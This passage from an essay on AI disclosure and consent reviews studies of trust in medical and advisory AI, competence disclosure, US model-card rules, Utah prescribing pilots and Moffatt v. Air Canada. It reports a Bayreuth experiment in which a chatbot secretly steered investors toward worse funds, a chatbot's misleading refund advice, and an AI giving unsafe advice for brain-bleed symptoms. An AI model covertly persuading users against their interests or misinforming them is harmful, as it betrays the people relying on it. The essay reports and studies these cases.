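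### Patients who feel their case is unusual

People can also avoid an algorithm they have never seen fail. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered some business students a free stress assessment by a doctor and others one by a computer. The researchers quoted the same accuracy for both, but 40 per cent of students signed up when offered the doctor, compared with 26 per cent when offered the computer.

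They attributed the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss her particular circumstances. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. The worry did not put people off when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* adds that patients are also put off by the beliefs that medical AI performs worse than comparable humans and that they cannot hold it accountable for mistakes in the same way.

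Some of this reluctance may be sensible. The students knew that the computer was as accurate as the doctor on average, but either could be more or less accurate for an unusual patient. The belief about accountability may be correct, since it would be hard to find someone to sue over a chatbot's advice. A patient's worry about uniqueness neglect is mistaken only if the AI ignores her particulars less than she fears, which depends on the system.

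### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reviewed the earlier evidence in *Algorithm appreciation* and found it mixed. People relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation of surgery than a computer's. Other experiments had the opposite result.

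Logg and colleagues measured how far people revise their estimates after receiving advice. For example, a participant who guessed that a person in a photograph weighed 150 pounds, received advice of 170, and changed the guess to 160 had moved half the distance. Some participants were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm moved further towards it, both when estimating weights and when forecasting which songs would be popular or who would be attracted to whom. Academics asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

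People's preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave its advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Logg's results are more compatible with Dietvorst's than the names "algorithm appreciation" and "algorithm aversion" suggest. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. In Dietvorst's admissions task, people who had seen no predictions were also more confident in the model than in themselves, and those who watched it make predictions lost that confidence. Someone may therefore go from trusting a system too much to trusting it too little without ever judging it accurately.

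### What the meta-analyses add

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of people dealing with an AI would respond less favourably than the average person dealing with a human, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues describe the aversion as dependent on context, changing quickly, and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

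Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why studies conflict on whether people prefer AI or humans. They proposed that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, the team drew on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate each setting on both points. People preferred AI for tasks where they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment, such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Otherwise, they preferred a human.

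On this account, the same person could happily let an AI check her refund but refuse to let it assess her headache. It would also explain why patients who feel unusual are the most reluctant, since they see more need for personal treatment.

Both of Qin's conditions concern what people *believe* about the AI. The meta-analysis predicts that a caller will prefer whichever of the nurse and the AI they think spots brain bleeds more reliably, but it doesn't show whether the caller is right. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a third synthesis with 287 results, found that acceptance depends on how human the AI seems as well as on its capability, so an organisation could make a chatbot more acceptable by giving it a warmer manner without making it more accurate.

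### Relying on advice that is wrong

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested how people respond to good and bad advice. They showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones.

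In one study, participants could not reliably tell doctors' answers from an AI's. They found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were about as inclined to act on them, which in some cases would have meant following potentially harmful advice or seeking unnecessary care. They were rating answers to other people's questions rather than deciding about their own health. But most patients reading a chatbot's reply also have only the text to judge it by.

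#### A model that did well alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial that followed people through whole conversations with a language model. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient ought to consider. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two scenarios each and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. Some could use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

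When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

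Accuracy fell during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

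Accuracy fell further after the AI had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. The people using them listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, hardly any better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Overtrust explains only part of this result, since many users passed over correct suggestions. The result is better evidence that people cannot tell an AI's good advice from its bad. It also shows that an AI's measured competence can depend on how it is tested. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time by itself and 65.7 per cent of the time in conversation, while its users did so about a third of the time. The last figure is the one that matters to a patient, and Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients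 predicted it well.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully. Today's models are also much stronger than those three. A system that asked better questions could get some of the information that users left out, but they would still have to recognise and follow its best suggestion.

#### A chatbot with something to sell

An AI can also identify the right answer and still recommend the wrong one. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which people invested in one of two imaginary funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent.

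Which fund is better depends only on the size of the payment. An investor who pays in 45 units at a time has 43 left after A's charge and keeps 91 per cent of whatever they grow into, which is equivalent to investing 39.1 units without charges. With B she has 39 left and keeps 97 per cent, equivalent to 37.8, so A is better. If she pays in 100, the figures are 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. B is better above about 67 units, however the market performs, because both funds follow the same index. For any payment above or below that amount, one fund is therefore the wrong choice, whether the investor is cautious or reckless.

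Greubel and colleagues gave some investors a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When asked neutrally, the same model had picked the better fund 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the researchers instructed it to promote one fund or the other, chosen at random, without telling the investors. For a second group, the chatbot acted as their bank's adviser. These investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Others chatted with a human adviser who stood to earn a commission.

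Share of investors who chose the better fund, in per cent:

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore helped or harmed people a great deal, depending on its instructions, and the bank's interest made no significant difference to its influence. It also steered people more strongly than the lay advisers did. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because it is based on only 200 investors.

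Good judgement gave investors limited protection against a chatbot's bad advice. Among those who had paid in enough for fund B to be the better choice, 87.7 per cent chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot recommended fund A.

The investors may have disregarded the bank's interest because they could not tell which fund it favoured. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who read the chatbot's full instructions moved about half as far towards its position. In the Bayreuth study, accurate information about the model's competence could also have misled investors. A report that the model finds the better fund 99 per cent of the time would have made them more confident in a chatbot that was acting against the interests of half of them.

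### Why people misjudge an AI

People cannot test a service on every question before using it, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely an AI was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they changed nothing, because the questions seemed unrelated, such as one about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic. When the questions seemed related, they revised their estimates, and were more likely to do so after a wrong answer than after a right one.

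These inferences work well for people because human skills tend to go together. Anyone who can do advanced calculus can do basic calculus. Vafa and colleagues compare two imaginary models to show what happens when an AI's skills don't follow this pattern. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but someone who sees it solve a hard problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If a third of her questions are about single-variable calculus, a third of the answers she gets will be wrong, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

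Vafa and colleagues measured how well eight language models matched people's expectations of them, using a program trained to predict people's judgements. GPT-4, the largest, matched expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever she was more than 50 per cent confident in it. It matched them worst for a user who demanded 99 per cent confidence, as she might for medical advice, because people drew overconfident conclusions from what it got right. The scores at the 99 per cent threshold were close (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model), so the ranking is weaker evidence than the overconfidence behind it. Llama-2, another of the eight, correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

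In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) describe an error they call human projection, in which people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school maths problems. It got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

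#### How projection leads to bad choices

In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so it was best to give only the hard problems to the AI. By the end, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for both kinds. They seem to have reasoned that whichever is better at the hard problems must also be better at the easy ones.

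That figure was for an AI that had a name and seemed to type out its answers. When the researchers presented the same system as an anonymous "black box", the share fell to 15 per cent, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that giving a service chatbot a human name and manner may lead customers to expect a person's pattern of strengths, even when they know it is an AI.

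Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children, and most of its answers are very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some of its real mistakes. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to put the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could imagine making the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more understandable kind.

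Anthis and colleagues expected a similar reaction to their diagram tool but did not find one. People who saw it fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, while those who saw it fail at complicated ones bid 25 cents, and the difference was not significant. Errors on easy tasks did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. Strange errors may put users off more in a conversation, where the AI talks like a person, than in a drawing tool.

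#### A single impression of the whole system

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI (2023)* reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction (2026)* reports that users of language models similarly form one overall impression and carry it from task to task. Products such as ChatGPT probably encourage this by offering writing, arithmetic and medical advice through the same text box.

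Fluent writing also makes an AI's competence harder to judge. A person usually needs some medical knowledge to write a clear, confident and well-organised explanation of a symptom, but a language model can write one whether or not the content is right. Shekar's participants had little besides the quality of the writing to judge by. Someone who has seen an AI write an excellent letter of complaint may take it as evidence that the AI can recognise a brain bleed, though it is good evidence only that the AI writes well.

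People also misjudge AI help with everyday tasks that they could easily check. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction (2026)* reports that participants expected an AI to speed up 18 of 24 short tasks, but the AI made a significant difference to the time taken on only three.

#### Overrating what we know about doctors

A caller choosing between an AI and a nurse also needs to judge the nurse accurately. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box, and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. When asked to explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, people find that they understand it less well than they thought. The same often happens when people try to explain how a zip works.

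A patient who objects that nobody can explain the AI may be applying a test that her doctor would also fail. This does not make the AI a better choice, but some apparent distrust of machines is really unearned confidence in people, which a clinic cannot correct by disclosing more about its AI.

### What knowing that it is an AI leaves unsettled

Suppose two people with severe headaches ring a clinic and both hear "You are talking to an AI". One hangs up because the AI she has at home keeps misunderstanding her. The other does whatever the AI tells him because a chatbot helped him fill in a difficult tax form last week. The notice was true and both understood it, but neither learned from it how well this system recognises a brain bleed, so each judged it by how a different system had done a different job.

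The European Commission hopes that such notices will help people calibrate their trust. A general warning can do this for people who trust AI too much, but some callers already trust it too little, and the same warning lowers their trust further.

People might eventually correct these beliefs through experience, as they do with other products. But the quality of an AI's advice is harder to learn, because patients seldom find out whether the advice was right and developers can change the model without telling them. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, the system never changed and participants got immediate feedback on 60 decisions, but many still chose badly.

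The woman's mistake does not invalidate her refusal. The man's mistake casts doubt on his consent because, although he knows an AI is answering him, he is wrong about how much he can rely on it.

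## What people would need to know about competence, and what can stand in for it

Suppose the clinic had told both callers how often its AI gives the right advice. A single overall rate could still have misled them, as an invented example shows. Four out of five people who ring a bank's helpline have a routine request, such as replacing a lost card. The rest have an unusual one, such as closing the account of a parent who died abroad. Callers can choose between an AI and a member of staff, and the bank knows what percentage of requests each resolves:

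| | Routine (80% of requests) | Unusual (20% of requests) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 40 | 84 |
| Staff | 85 | 80 | 84 |

The bank could truthfully announce that its AI is as good as its staff. But staff are twice as likely as the AI to resolve an unusual request, and the AI does somewhat better on routine ones. If callers knew the separate rates and chose accordingly, the helpline would resolve 92 per cent of requests, even if neither the AI nor the staff improved.

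### Callers who cannot classify their own problem

A caller can use the separate rates only if she knows whether her request is routine. Choosing the AI raises her chances by 10 points if the request is routine and lowers them by 40 if it isn't, so the AI is the better choice only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is routine. Since 80 per cent of requests are routine, a caller with no idea does equally well either way, but one with even a slight reason to think her request is unusual has a better chance with staff.

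Callers' mistakes quickly erase the benefit. If *m* is the share of callers with unusual requests who think their requests are routine, and *r* is the share of callers with routine requests who think theirs are unusual, the helpline resolves 92 − 8*m* − 8*r* per cent. When callers guess, *m* and *r* add up to 1 and the rate falls back to 84 per cent.

Bank customers can often classify their requests correctly, but patients often can't. The woman with the severe headache rings the clinic because she doesn't know whether she has a migraine or a bleed, so the AI's success rate for each diagnosis wouldn't help her. The clinic would have to give success rates for symptoms she can observe, such as a headache that came on within seconds.

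Otherwise the AI has to recognise the hard cases and hand them to staff. Suppose the bank's AI hands over 75 per cent of the unusual requests and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the routine ones. The helpline then resolves about 89 per cent of all requests, and staff take only 23 per cent of the calls. It resolves 70 per cent of the unusual requests, compared with 40 per cent if the AI handled them all and 80 per cent if they went straight to staff. A caller who knows that her problem is unusual is therefore still better off asking for a person.

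Handing over to a human is also hardest in the cases where it matters most, because the AI may not recognise that they are hard. In the Oxford trial, an AI told someone with the symptoms of a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Competence disclosure that helped these callers choose would need at least the following:

- **Success by task.** The organisation should describe tasks in words callers would use. A medical service should also separate missed emergencies from needless trips to hospital, because an AI can avoid nearly all of one by causing many of the other.
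- **The human comparison.** This has to cover the same mix of requests. Once the bank's AI starts handing over hard cases, it resolves 91 per cent of the calls it keeps, while staff resolve 82 per cent of theirs. The AI looks better only because staff now get most of the difficult work.
- **Typical failures.** A caller who knows that the AI sometimes invents refund rules can check the rule before she pays.
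- **The date and method of the test.** Developers change their models, so last year's figures may describe a different system. Figures from tests without real users are also a poor guide, since the models in the Oxford trial did far better alone than people did with their help.

The organisation also has to define success honestly. If a helpline counts a request as resolved whenever the caller hangs up, its success rate will include callers who gave up.

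Callers can't listen to all of this at the start of a phone call, but the part that affects their choice is short. The bank's AI could say, "I'm an AI. I'm good at everyday requests, but if you're calling because someone has died, our staff solve twice as many of those cases as I do." A caller can act on that without percentages, and the bank could publish the full figures for anyone who wants to check.

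### Whether people use such information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested what people do when some AI systems are good, others are bad, and all cost the same. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants earned money for right answers and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The researchers then replaced the ten systems with new ones, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

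Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. This imitates an AI that does well on a published test but badly on the cases its users bring. The design implies these chances of a right answer, in per cent, for someone who delegates:

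| Bad systems out of ten | Picking any system | Picking one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 67.5 | 80.6 |
| Six | 45 | 65 |
| Nine | 22.5 | 33.8 |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time without AI. When six systems were bad, delegating should therefore have been worthwhile only with the score. When nine were bad, people should have ignored the AIs even with the score, because three of the four high-scoring systems were bad.

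The accuracy score did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems. With three bad systems, people who saw the score got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than people who saw only names. With six they got 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no significant gain. People without scores learned little from the feedback. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

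A further 30 participants faced nine bad systems but also saw a rating of the data behind each system, so they could tell for certain which one was good. They still delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions to it, and earned about a fifth less than if they had always done so. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some people were overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

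The experiment gives some support to disclosing competence, because even an incomplete figure helped people choose better. But it also shows that a flattering score misleads most when most systems are bad, and the developers of bad systems have the most to gain from publishing one. Helpline callers may use the figures less well than these participants, who had all passed a comprehension check and knew that the figures affected their pay. The participants also chose between an AI and themselves, whereas a caller chooses between an AI and a nurse.

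The participants who kept deciding for themselves knew what the good system could do and had the right to refuse it, so disclosure did not fail. Their choices alone don't show whether they were making a mistake or accepting worse results to keep control they valued.

### The American rule that ends in December

The United States has required information of this kind, but for clinicians, under a rule that mostly ends on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the rule's history. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to supply 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert. The attributes include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, how its developer validated it, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also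 includes uses for which the tool is not suitable. People often call this set of information a model card. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the office in the US health department that certifies the software, encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!"

In December 2025 the same office proposed to abolish the model cards. According to Healthcare Dive, the office wrote that it had no public evidence that they had improved patient care, for example by getting untested algorithms removed. The California Department of Justice (2026) urged it to reconsider, calling the proposal a step backwards for accountability. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in late October. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but it still abolished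 the model cards. It also removed a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the change, and some replied that the cards were mainly for the committees that buy and check a hospital's software. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes will now have to require them in its contracts.

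Patients lose little directly, because the rule never entitled them to see the cards and did not clearly apply to a chatbot that a clinic bought separately for its website. They may lose more indirectly, because a clinic can pass on accuracy figures only if somebody has measured them, and fewer developers are now required to do so.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

The office's complaint about unopened model cards is familiar. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, makes the general case that mandatory disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly give it up. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, organisations must present them clearly, and people must notice, read, understand and use them. Usually at least one of these steps fails. Each notice also competes with all the others a person receives.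 Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and requires almost nothing of them, and that most people facing an unfamiliar choice want advice rather than data.

Much of this applies to an AI's accuracy figures. In the German study of nutrition texts, fewer than half the readers noticed a one-sentence statement about AI. Even fewer would notice a page of success rates behind a link, yet a clinic that published one could claim that its patients were informed.

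But the objection is much stronger against a page of statistics than against one sentence at the moment of choice. "Our staff solve twice as many" is advice on a decision the caller is already making. The full figures can also be useful without every caller reading them. Journalists and regulators can read them, and a bank that must publish a 40 per cent success rate has a reason to improve it or to stop sending those calls to the AI. Those who repealed the model cards overlooked these readers.

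### Whether consent requires understanding

People who don't read a disclosure may also fail to give valid consent. On the usual view, which Faden and Beauchamp share, people must substantially understand a proposal to authorise it. Studies of clinical trials regularly find that volunteers misunderstand some of what the researchers told them, so on this view many of them did not validly consent.

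The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich reject this view in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They argue that disclosure and understanding protect against different wrongs. Someone who withholds relevant facts can control another person's decision, and consent obtained by such control is invalid. Understanding is necessary because people can't agree to something without knowing what it is. So a person has to understand that she is being asked for consent, what she would be agreeing to, and that she may refuse. She doesn't have to understand everything the other party must tell her.

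Suppose the clinic had plainly told the man who rang about his headache that its AI misses more brain bleeds than its nurses do, and he had paid no attention because a chatbot had once helped him with his tax form. Millum and Bromwich could accept his consent, since he knew that an AI was advising him and that he could ask for a nurse, and the clinic had hidden nothing. On the usual view his consent is doubtful, because he was wrong about a fact that mattered. Manson and O'Neill's theory of waivers seems closer to Millum and Bromwich's view, since it makes consent depend mainly on whether the two sides communicated honestly.

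Critics can reply that a disclosure with no chance of being understood protects only the organisation. If the clinic knows that most callers ignore the sentence about brain bleeds, it seems wrong to keep reading it out and change nothing. Millum and Bromwich can agree that this is wrong but say that the clinic has failed in its duty to care for its patients, not in its duty to get their consent.

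The two views differ less if the clinic has no figures comparing its AI with a human. On the usual view, nobody can understand a comparison that nobody has made. On Millum and Bromwich's view, the clinic can't have withheld that comparison, so a clinic that never tests its AI might seem to have done nothing wrong. American and British courts closed a similar loophole for doctors by asking what the doctor knew *or ought to have known*. If the same standard applied to a clinic's AI, the clinic would have to measure the AI's performance before asking patients to consent.

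### Licences and tests

Patients accept treatment without accuracy figures for their doctors, and few ask for them. They assume that the doctor is licensed, that colleagues supervise junior doctors, and that they can sue if things go badly wrong. If similar safeguards worked for AI, a caller could reasonably agree to an automated service without judging its competence herself.

A licence is the hardest of these stand-ins to copy for an AI. Examiners test a new doctor on a small sample of medicine and infer the rest, but a model's skills are too uneven for that. A licence for an AI would have to cover particular tasks, based on testing it on those tasks with the kind of people who would use it. It would also have to lapse when the developer changed the model substantially, because a model's skills, unlike a doctor's training, can change all at once.

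### Supervision that loosens: the Utah pilots

Utah is trying something close to a licence for particular tasks. Doctronic's AI handles repeat prescriptions there, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three pilots added in October, for acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the first in which an AI writes new prescriptions rather than renewing old ones. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how doctors check it. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

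1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each prescription afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Doctronic's checks loosen in a similar way after the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

This is roughly how hospitals treat junior doctors, and its advantage over a benchmark is that reviewers see the AI's decisions about actual patients. It gives less reassurance about rarer errors. If reviewers find no errors in the first 100 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent (the usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the number of cases). After 250 error-free renewals, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. An AI that made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals would have a 78 per cent chance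 of making none in its first 250. Once reviewers checked only a tenth of renewals, they would see such an error about once in every 10,000 renewals.

A 3 per cent chance of the wrong acne cream may be tolerable, since a patient can stop using it. The same evidence would be far too weak for a heart drug, or for deciding whether a headache needs a scan. The number of cases at each stage should grow with the harm an error could do, and the count should restart with each new version of the model. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see, but a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

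A pilot in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, offers some evidence of what human review can find. The pilot, called WISeR, uses AI in six states to help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not approved.

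These figures may be less damning than they sound, because an AI that passed every doubtful request to a clinician would also produce them. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests, and without the reviewers' record nobody outside the programme would have known what the AI was doing. Medicare had already sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors without announcing it.

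Staged review changes what a patient most needs to hear. Nolla's 50th patient can rely on the physician who reads her prescription, even if she knows nothing about the AI. Its 600th patient probably can't, but she has several hundred earlier cases to go on. A company could fairly tell her that no doctor will check her prescription first, and tell her how often doctors disagreed with the AI in the cases they checked.

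### Liability: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

If nobody prevents an error, the organisation can still pay for it. The best-known case about a customer service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with this policy. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used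 "misleading words".

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had negligently given them misleading information, and that they had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

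Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer, so knowing that the service was automated did not shift the risk of error onto the customer. Moffatt also did not need to know how often the chatbot was wrong. On this reasoning, customers can rely on what a company's AI tells them, and the company has a financial reason to find out how reliable it is.

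Lawyers have been careful not to make too much of the case. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) calls it an incremental development of the law, and legal academic Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company with a well-drafted disclaimer might do better.

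Moffatt's claim was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, a published policy that contradicted it, and a loss the tribunal could calculate to the cent. The woman with the headache would have none of these, and, as the medical cases showed, she would have to prove that a nurse would have done better. Even with an easy case, Moffatt took 15 months to win the money, and few people will go to that trouble for $650.

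Medical claims also raise the question of who should pay. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and health care organisations each to answer for their own part. That is fair to physicians, who may have had no say in choosing the system. But a patient could face three defendants who each blame the other two, unless the law lets her recover all her damages from one of them and leaves them to divide the cost.

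Liability can also work against disclosing how competent an AI is. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. If the bank in the invented example warned callers that its AI fails on most unusual requests, it could argue that anyone who relied on the AI for one had been unreasonable. A vague warning that the AI "may make mistakes" would give the bank the same defence without telling customers anything useful. Lawmakers who want accurate figures would need to specify that publishing them does not excuse the AI's errors.

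These safeguards mostly establish whether a service is good enough to offer. The bank's AI might pass every test for routine requests, have staff checking a sample of its calls, and belong to a company that always pays for its mistakes. A caller whose father died abroad would still be half as likely to get help from it as from the person she could have asked for, and she couldn't learn that from a licence or an insurance policy.

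## When a notice is enough and when people must say yes

Suppose a bank accurately tells a caller that its AI fails on most unusual requests, and she stays on the line. She may have decided to try the AI, or she may be waiting for it to transfer her to a person. The bank could find out by asking whether she agrees to use the AI, but then it would also have to ask everyone who calls about a lost card.

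### What people agree to by carrying on

A general notice costs an organisation the least. If a clinic's website says the clinic uses AI, a patient who books an appointment has agreed, at most, to deal with a clinic that uses AI somewhere. She hasn't agreed to let an AI assess her headache, because nobody raised that with her. Many patients never see the notice, and others come across it among the forms they sign on arrival. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls this "front-door consent", since the patient can only accept the whole bundle of terms or go without care there.

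A patient's decision to carry on is harder to interpret when the notice says that an AI "may" answer. The patient might be content with either an AI or a person, or might be gambling on getting a person, and the clinic can't tell which. Only a patient who is content with either has authorised the AI. Many patients may be gambling, as the unsure players in Petrova's trust games seem to have done. The notice also stays true if the clinic's AI goes from answering 5 per cent of messages in January to 95 per cent in December, even though a patient's chance of reaching a person falls from 95 per cent to 5.

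Carrying on after "You are talking to an AI" is much better evidence of agreement, because the patient knows what is answering her and lets it deal with the matter she came about. Her agreement still doesn't count if she missed the sentence or had nowhere else to go, and it may not cover a new task that comes up during the conversation. Suppose a man asks a pharmacy's chatbot when the pharmacy opens, and it offers to check whether his medicines are safe to take together. He was told he was talking to an AI, but he accepted that only for a question about opening hours. On Manson and O'Neill's theory, people waive particular claims for particular purposes, so the pharmacy should tell him at that point that no pharmacist will see the result, and ask whether he wants to go on.

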